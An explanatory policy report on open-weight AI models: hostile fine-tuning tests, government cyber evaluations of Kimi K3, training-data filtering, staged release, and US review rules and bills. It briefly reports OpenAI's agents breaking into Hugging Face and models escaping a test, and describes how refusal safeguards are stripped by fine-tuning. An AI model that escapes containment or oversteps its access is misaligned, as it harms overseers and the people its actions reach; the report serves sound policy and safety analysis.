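Extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version got through a simulated network without hints. The model often failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Those weaknesses made gpt-oss less dangerous in August 2025, but developers work hardest to fix weaknesses of this kind.

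Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have underestimated the model's abilities. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn that many small increases in risk could add up.

### Later tests by developers

Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found such a test only for gpt-oss. The documentation for six of the families mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned staged release. Developers may have run tests without writing about them, but users and regulators cannot take unreported tests into account.

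Thinking Machines, the American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, ran a test of this kind. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, early access for four outside organisations, and versions of both models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The outside testers looked at general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its users' work.

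Thinking Machines concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. But it used a weaker form of fine-tuning than OpenAI did, as it describes training the models to stop refusing but not training them to get better at biology or hacking. It also doesn't report the scores behind its conclusions, so readers can't judge how close the models came to their rivals. Its use of four outside testers improved on the gpt-oss study, in which outsiders had a smaller role.

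### The UK-US evaluation of Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model before its weights are released, if they get access in time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that it finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Testers had a better opportunity with Kimi K3, because Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI, the British government's testing body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

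One of their two tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on 20 tasks on average.

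The second test was the 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used to compare GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes carry out a full attack on a small, poorly defended network without help once someone has given it access. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

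The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which the public versions keep. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap between K3 and what a criminal can get from a closed model's public version may therefore be smaller than the gap in their test scores.

The evaluation came out four days before the planned release, so it could have changed Moonshot's decision, but there was little pressure on the company to delay. Moonshot had already announced the date, neither government could order a Beijing company to wait, and the two bodies set no score above which the weights should stay private. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned.

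The results were also an incomplete basis for a decision. They covered only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run. The two bodies reported no test of a fine-tuned version. The results did show that K3 was better at hacking than the best open-weight model of the previous month. Under a marginal-risk test, that finding should have led Moonshot to investigate further before publishing.

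To influence such a release, evaluators would need the weights several weeks earlier, permission to fine-tune them, and the developer's promise not to set a release date before reading the results. Without these, an early evaluation is still useful as a warning to defenders, though four days is very short notice.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Some safeguards might survive release, such as keeping a model from learning about biological weapons, since an attacker would then have to teach it the material. A model trained only to refuse questions about these weapons may still have the knowledge, and further training can bring it out.

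*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by filtering the data for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A program first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of specialist biology words, which leaves more than 90% of documents unflagged. A small AI model then reads the flagged documents and removes those that look dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

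The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering the training text. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using harmless biology questions related to weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered model, but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can accidentally weaken other safeguards, did not bring the knowledge back.

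However, the filtered models could still answer well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer, much as a web search would. An additional safeguard that scrambles how the model processes such passages prevented this, but it failed when the team also fine-tuned the model. The models were small and not very capable, and multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of whether someone could carry out an attack.

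O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training for someone with the equipment. They think good training material may be harder for an attacker to get. The research dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, which is an obstacle for an individual but not for a government.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused an earlier filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject, while halving the material probably leaves a large model with plenty to learn from. A developer's statement that it "filtered the data" is therefore worth little without a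 test of the finished model.

Three studies from 2026 take the method further:

- *Finer filtering.* *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) deals with the problem that a few unwanted passages can cause a filter to discard a whole useful document. It filters individual tokens instead.
- *Biological models.* *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, and larger models tended to lose more. This is encouraging, because one worry was that bigger models would work out the missing material for themselves.
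- *Active suppression.* Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

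All three are early results, and the last comes from a model thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. The protein study calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

Filtering is also least promising for hacking, where the evidence of misuse is strongest. Hacking draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, so a developer could hardly remove a model's ability to hack without damaging its ability to program. Filtering is more promising for biological threats because they depend partly on specific facts from a limited number of documents. It does not seem to work for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse, which a model can learn from almost anywhere.

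### The open technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, in five groups:

| Group | Number of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Whether filtering can limit abilities that are also useful, such as security skills |
| Training models to resist changes | 3 | How to stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies |
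| Testing modified models | 4 | Which kinds of modification a worst-case test needs to include |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | How to keep part of a model on the developer's servers without outsiders reconstructing it |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | How to mark weights so that the mark survives fine-tuning and compression |

The testing problems matter most when deciding whether to release a model's weights. People can fine-tune a model, merge it with another, compress it or alter its internal signals directly, and a safeguard that withstands one kind of change may fail against another. Nobody can test every combination, and researchers do not yet know which few tests would represent the rest. Developers' own results have been too optimistic. Some reported that their safeguards withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the best of these lasted only several hundred when other researchers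 attacked them.

A law requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are permanent would therefore ban nearly all capable open-weight models. Lawmakers could instead require a worst-case test, which would be practical because it measures what a model can do once its safeguards are removed.

### Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can give more people access step by step and learn from each group before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines describes several stages, each with its own purpose:

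| Stage | Purpose | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Build tools that detect or block attacks | Yes |
| White-box access for vetted researchers | Study how safeguards fail and what the model could do at worst | Only if the weights stay on machines it controls |
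| Monitored access for the public | See what kinds of misuse appear | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Let anyone use, study and change the model | No |

Thinking Machines says a model need not reach the last stage. The company has a commercial interest in the second stage because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service, but such services do offer many of the benefits of open weights without the loss of control.

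Özcan and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2025, with four outcomes instead of a sequence. Most models would remain free to download. Verified researchers could download more dangerous ones, much as medical researchers apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. Others could use such models in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment without seeing the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these would stay private. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, likewise calls in *Can open weight models ever be safe* for stricter conditions as models become more advanced.

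Neither proposal sets a score for moving a model from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines acknowledges this and promises a fuller framework. Tse and colleagues go a little further by sorting models into three zones. A green model can go straight to open release, but only if the risk would be acceptable even with its safeguards removed. A yellow model needs restricted or gradual release, and a red one stays private until the developer has assessed it again. Assigning a model to a zone still takes judgement, partly because Tse and colleagues want the risk limit to depend on how well society could cope with an attack.

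Technical compromises between open and closed release are not ready for large models. A developer could give users part of a model and keep the rest on its servers, but this slows the model down and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that the model runs only on inputs the developer has approved. Casper and colleagues report that current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, far short of the hundreds of billions in a leading open model.

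The best-known staged release is GLM-5.3, which security partners tested for two weeks before Z.ai published the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI said it was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia and Z.ai later wrote a risk framework together. Z.ai also launched a public register of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, which suggests that defenders can benefit from a model before its release.

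The two-week delay was short, however, compared with the median of 43 days that known exploited flaws take to repair. Z.ai announced its length at the start and released the weights on time. During the delay, partners could find flaws and Z.ai could strengthen the model's refusals, though users can remove those. It is less clear what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. A staged release is a real safeguard only if the developer says beforehand what would stop the release.

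### Later improvements, costs and rival releases

One objection to this testing is that it measures a model on one day, while people will go on improving the model for years. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, for example, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from later training. Yet it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai says its hacking skill grew faster than expected. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was only five weeks old when Z.ai announced the new model. An outsider with enough money and skill could have tried to improve the published GLM-5.2 weights in the same way.

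Even a good worst-case test can therefore understate what a model will be able to do a year later, which is a reason to leave a margin between the test result and the limit. Developers could set the margin by measuring how much earlier open models improved in the year after release. If scores on a hacking test typically rose by half, the developer should treat a model that scored 30% as if it had scored 45% when deciding whether to release it. Nobody seems to have produced such a figure yet.

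Cost is a weaker objection. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million, which is a lot for a university group or a start-up. But small developers need not copy the whole study. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their gains in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser, and Thinking Machines' test concentrated on removing refusals. A small developer could do that part and compare the result with models already available. Tse and colleagues would accept simpler tests for models well below the best closed ones. This exception should depend on the model's abilities in each dangerous field, because a small specialised model could be weak overall but unusually good at biology. A government institute could run the expensive tests for the few small developers whose models come close to a limit.

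The hardest objection to answer is that one careful developer changes little if others publish anyway. This is largely true of a model weaker than one people can already download. Withholding the weights of the strongest open model gives defenders more time, but perhaps not much. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, Moonshot released the more capable K3 on 27 July, and GLM-5.3 followed on 28 August. If Moonshot had withheld K3, attackers would have waited about a month for a comparable model, less time than it usually takes to fix a serious flaw.

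Marginal-risk tests can make this worse, because each release raises the baseline for the next. OpenAI defended gpt-oss partly by pointing to DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Thinking Machines defended Inkling by pointing to models that were already available. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this only if most leading open-weight developers, including those in China, accepted it.

A careful developer can still influence the others by publishing its methods. Thinking Machines says it based its own fine-tuning test on OpenAI's study. The framework that Z.ai co-wrote recommends testing models after hostile fine-tuning, a step that Z.ai's 2025 documentation for GLM-4.5 did not mention. If these tests become routine, developers will at least be able to compare results and see when one of them is about to release a model much more dangerous than those already available.

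## The US pre-release review and its exemption for open models

The United States has a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and on 4 August officials met with selected companies to show them a written framework for it. People familiar with the meeting told reporters that the framework leaves out open-weight models. If they are right, OpenAI could submit its next closed model for review, but an American company preparing to release an equally capable open-weight model could not.

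### From testing agreements to the June order

Some developers already gave the government access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI promised a federal standards body access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model whose hacking capabilities alarmed officials.

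Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had concerns. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version. The signed order shortened the review from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues.

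The order's text is public, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the review as follows:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
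2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. The order provides no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part and no power to block a release. It also rules out using this section of the order to justify a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models. The order gives developers no legal rights, so a company whose review took 45 days could not sue under it.

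Nothing in the order distinguishes open models from closed ones. That distinction came two months later, in the framework.

### The directive that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the directive as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The American public lost access to the models too, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

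The legal basis was doubtful. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a user has only potential access to answers a model has not yet generated, and the bureau in charge of export controls has said potential access does not count as an export. The government could in principle have added the models themselves to its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

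OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI also said that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

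Both interventions worked only because the developers had not published the weights.

### What the August framework reportedly contains

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Staff presented it the next day to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting and who may misremember details. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The table separates the published order from these accounts, which come mainly from another Axios *Scoop* about the August meeting.

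| | The June order | The August framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open models | No separate treatment | Excluded; the framework also disclaims any restriction on them after release |
| Timing | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review of a version as close to public release as possible |
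| Who is in charge | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
| Security | Suitable protection against leaks, insiders and theft of trade secrets | High-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them | No clear criteria; foreign governments may or may not qualify |
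| Incidents before release | No provision | No process for reporting them publicly |

The sources say the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they made one. That may work for OpenAI, which talks to officials regularly, but it is little help to a company with its first strong model. The framework as described could also cover a closed model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons, whereas the order's benchmark covers only hacking.

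It is also unclear whose employees would lose access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the restriction as applying to the developer's staff. If so, the developer would have to stop or limit its internal use of the model for up to a month, which could be expensive because AI companies use their newest models for research. If the restriction applies to government staff, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would attract attackers.

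Reviewing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to what customers will get, but it comes too late to catch problems during internal use. An unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and a review just before launch would have missed the danger.

### Why the framework is still secret

The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither classifies the framework nor requires the government to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and ongoing changes to the document (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, Daily Signal, 2026).

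Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to do badly on tests they have seen. That reason does not apply to the rules for storing a model or applying for a review, a distinction that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, also made to Mitchell. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials told companies they would hold a public event about the framework later in August, so they seem to have had some interest in publicity.

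Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, has requested the document under freedom-of-information law. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for details, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October.

The public may also learn less from the tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carry out the order. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House asked the two companies in September to withhold models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems. Britain's AISI can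 test an open-weight model once it is released, but its access to closed American models may now depend on the US government as well as the developers.

### The case for exempting open models

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, gives the fullest defence of the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that open and closed models have different life cycles. The developer of a closed model controls the model, its safeguards and its release date, so reviewers can examine the product that customers will use. People start to fine-tune an open model, compress it and add tools to it as soon as they download it. He thinks a federal test of an open model could be out of date within days, yet still make the model look government-approved.

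He also wants the government to have models it can run itself. Agencies can adapt an open model without depending on one company's policies, finances or goodwill, and operators of critical infrastructure can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The administration has been in a legal fight since February with Anthropic, which it wants to label a "supply chain risk", so it has had reason to worry about depending on one company.

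Competition with China is the other main argument. Oktenli expects federal testing to make American open models slower and more expensive to release, while large companies could afford the legal costs more easily than small ones. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in July that the president's plans required "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. Representatives of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, attended the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before, though it isn't known whether he influenced the exemption.

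Oktenli is right that a test of the released version is weak evidence about later ones, especially if it measures refusals. But a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would show roughly what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. The result would become less reliable as fine-tuning methods improved, but it would stay useful for longer than a few days.

Oktenli's other arguments mostly concern a mandatory review, which the order rules out. A voluntary 30-day review would not stop an agency from running the model afterwards. It could delay an American developer's release by a month, which matters when Chinese companies release strong models every few weeks, but the developer could decline. He also says that capability should trigger scrutiny. On that principle, two equally capable models should both get a review, whether or not their developers plan to publish the weights.

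### The case against the exemption

The framework's pre-release review covers closed models but not open-weight ones. Yet open-weight developers have more to gain from an early warning because, unlike closed developers, they cannot repair or withdraw a model after release.

The reported clause against restricting open models after release is reasonable, since restrictions would do little about existing copies, but it doesn't justify skipping a review before release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's publication, so an assessment of that depth could fit into a 30-day review. A test that included hostile fine-tuning might take longer.

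For now the exemption probably leaves few dangerous American models unchecked, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Chinese companies have no wish to please Washington and would be unlikely to submit models voluntarily, so including open models in the review would do little about the ones that worry officials most. The exemption will matter more when an American company is ready to release an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones.

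Critics also worry that the exemption rewards developers for publishing weights. For a company with a successful closed model, the reward is small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would earn $50 million a month for six months. A review that delayed the launch by 30 days would cost the developer up to $50 million, or nothing if it could use that month to finish its own tests. Publishing the weights would avoid the delay, but other companies could then offer the same model more cheaply, and the developer might lose most of the $300 million.

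The incentive is stronger for a company that earns little from its model and is trying to catch up. Nolan reports that some people expect the exemption to help such companies. A developer might also skip a useful period of hosted testing to stay outside the review. The reported definition leaves unclear how officials would treat a model that starts closed but has a scheduled date for releasing its weights. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights, and Thinking Machines held back Inkling-Small while it finished testing. An American company that did either could plausibly call its model open from the start.

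Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that the exemption could also give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". It is unclear how, because American open models are exempt too and the framework places no new limits on Chinese ones. The boost would have to come from delays to closed American models, which could lead some customers to use downloadable models in the meantime.

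### Whether officials have extended the review

At the August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering adding open models to the review, Mitchell reported the next day. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The exemption would then have much less effect, since weaker open models would probably fall outside the review anyway.

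No such extension appears to have been announced by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the exemption is unchanged, because officials could revise a secret document and tell only the companies involved. In October, Conner still listed the framework's coverage as an open question.

If officials extend the review to open models, they would need to change the timing as well as the definition. The 30-day period should end before the developer publishes the weights, even if it has offered a hosted version for months.

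### How a voluntary review can work as a licence

The order does not require companies to get official approval before they can lawfully sell a model, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block such a licensing requirement if it had no basis in statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review nevertheless works like a licence. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its models to export controls, so OpenAI had strong reason to agree. It then waited 12 days for permission to launch broadly.

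The threat can work even if its legal basis is weak. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, sooner than a court would usually issue a final ruling, and a company can lose many customers in that time. A company that sells to the government may also be reluctant to sue.

This argument has supporters across the political spectrum. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also speaks of "de facto licensing", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar case in June. But Conner wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the Lawfare one, so they are not independent, and the evidence comes from one directive and one request, both made before the framework existed. There is no public sign that the Commerce Department acted because Anthropic had refused a review, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had said no.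 The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can take such steps in secret and without clear limits, and could use them against companies he dislikes.

Export controls are one source of pressure. Hayes and colleagues expect that voluntary terms could also enter government purchasing rules, security guidance for particular industries and private contracts. Suppose a bank asks every bidder whether the government has reviewed its model. A large closed developer can say yes. A smaller closed developer may not know how to apply, and an open-weight developer may not be eligible. The bank will probably choose the large developer, even though no official has banned the smaller companies' models.

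Open-weight developers could therefore lose from an exemption meant to help them. Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The fear may be exaggerated, because the government has not published a list of reviewed models that customers such as banks could consult. It would be more justified if developers of closed models started to advertise their reviews.

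Companies that officials did not invite to the preview have further disadvantages. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent. The White House says it is talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but those three commented on a draft that most others never saw. An uninvited company can't plan for a possible delay or judge whether its model is covered. It may also miss early access to other developers' models if its competitors become trusted partners.

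The administration could solve many of these problems without revealing its benchmark. It could publish how to apply, what the reviewers do with a model, how they choose trusted partners and how a company can challenge a request to delay. It could also let open-weight developers volunteer for review before they publish. The developer would still decide whether to publish, but a company that found its model unexpectedly good at hacking could change its mind about publishing while it still had the only copy.

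## Proposals to license, hold liable or protect those who publish weights

The federal review is voluntary, and officials reportedly leave open-weight developers out of it. Several bills in Congress would create binding duties. The strictest would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A think tank has instead proposed a legal reward for companies that publish weights on a schedule. None of these proposals is law yet, and any bill still pending in January 2027 would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

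### Two approaches from 2024

In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received more than 330 public comments and in July 2024 advised against restricting such models for now. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (Meyer and Tsang, 2024) describes the agency's alternative, in which the government would collect and evaluate evidence and act on what it found. The government could still restrict access to some models later.

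A month later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered open and closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to have protections against "unsafe post-training modifications". A closed developer can do both on its own servers. The shutdown duty covered only versions that the developer controlled, so it might not have required an open-weight developer to switch off downloaded copies, but Meyer and Tsang thought it unclear where control of a public model ends.

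The duty to prevent unsafe modifications would have been harder to meet. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data withstands modification better than most safeguards, but developers can't guarantee that a published model will resist every harmful change. The bill would also have banned contracts that shifted liability from the developer to users in exchange for access to a model, so a licence that made users responsible might not have protected a publisher. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

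A Senate bill from the following year, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), falls between the two. It would create a federal testing programme to give lawmakers evidence for permanent rules. The responsible secretary would have 360 days to recommend those rules, and the options to study include nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

### The bills in Congress

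*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI as of December 2026. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, though an earlier version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

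Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest proposal because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For an open-weight developer, that approval would amount to a licence to publish. Such a law would work best with separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights. If an official had approved the hosted version of Kimi K3 because of its filters, that approval should not have covered the downloadable weights, which anyone could run without those filters.

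Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors say in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. Violations would bring civil penalties, and the government could stop a model in an emergency.

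Critics say the SAFE AI Act would require federal permission to publish weights. That description better fits Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues identify as the bill with a full licensing regime. Jacobs calls the power in her SAFE AI Act "targeted emergency authority". A power to block releases can still work like a permit requirement if developers are afraid to release a model without asking first. OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before launching GPT-5.6 broadly, although no law required it to.

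Critics also say the bill would make publishers liable for versions that other people modify later. The sponsors' announcement mentions neither open weights nor modified versions. The sponsors promise civil penalties "for violations", which usually means fines for breaking the law's own rules, not compensation for people a model has harmed. Much would depend on how the bill defines a model. A developer that had to report incidents and reduce risks for every version derived from its weights could break the law because of something a stranger did, but the critics' fear would be exaggerated if the developer's duties covered only the weights it released.

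The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the audits described earlier. It would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

Senators have discussed a looser standard, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in September in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators already disagreed about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

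A duty of care could suit open weights fairly well, because what is reasonable can depend on how a developer releases its model. A closed developer could point to its monitoring and its record of banning criminals, while an open-weight developer would have to show what it did before publishing, such as a worst-case test. But nobody would know exactly what the duty required until officials or courts had decided some cases. A large company can pay lawyers to estimate that, but a university group probably can't.

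The AI Kill Switch Act would be the hardest for open-weight developers to obey. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to use it.

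OpenAI could comply for GPT-6 Astra, but a company that publishes a model's weights could not comply for copies others have downloaded. A strict reading would therefore ban open release of any model the bill covers. Congress might want such a ban for the most dangerous models, but it should then debate the ban openly. Otherwise, the bill needs a clause like SB 1047's that limits the duty to copies the developer controls.

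### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. Politico obtained the draft in October, and the company confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

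Outside evaluators would examine developers periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then have to petition a federal court to stop the developer, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

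Hashim thinks the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. But he credits the bill with good rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since said it will revise the bill.

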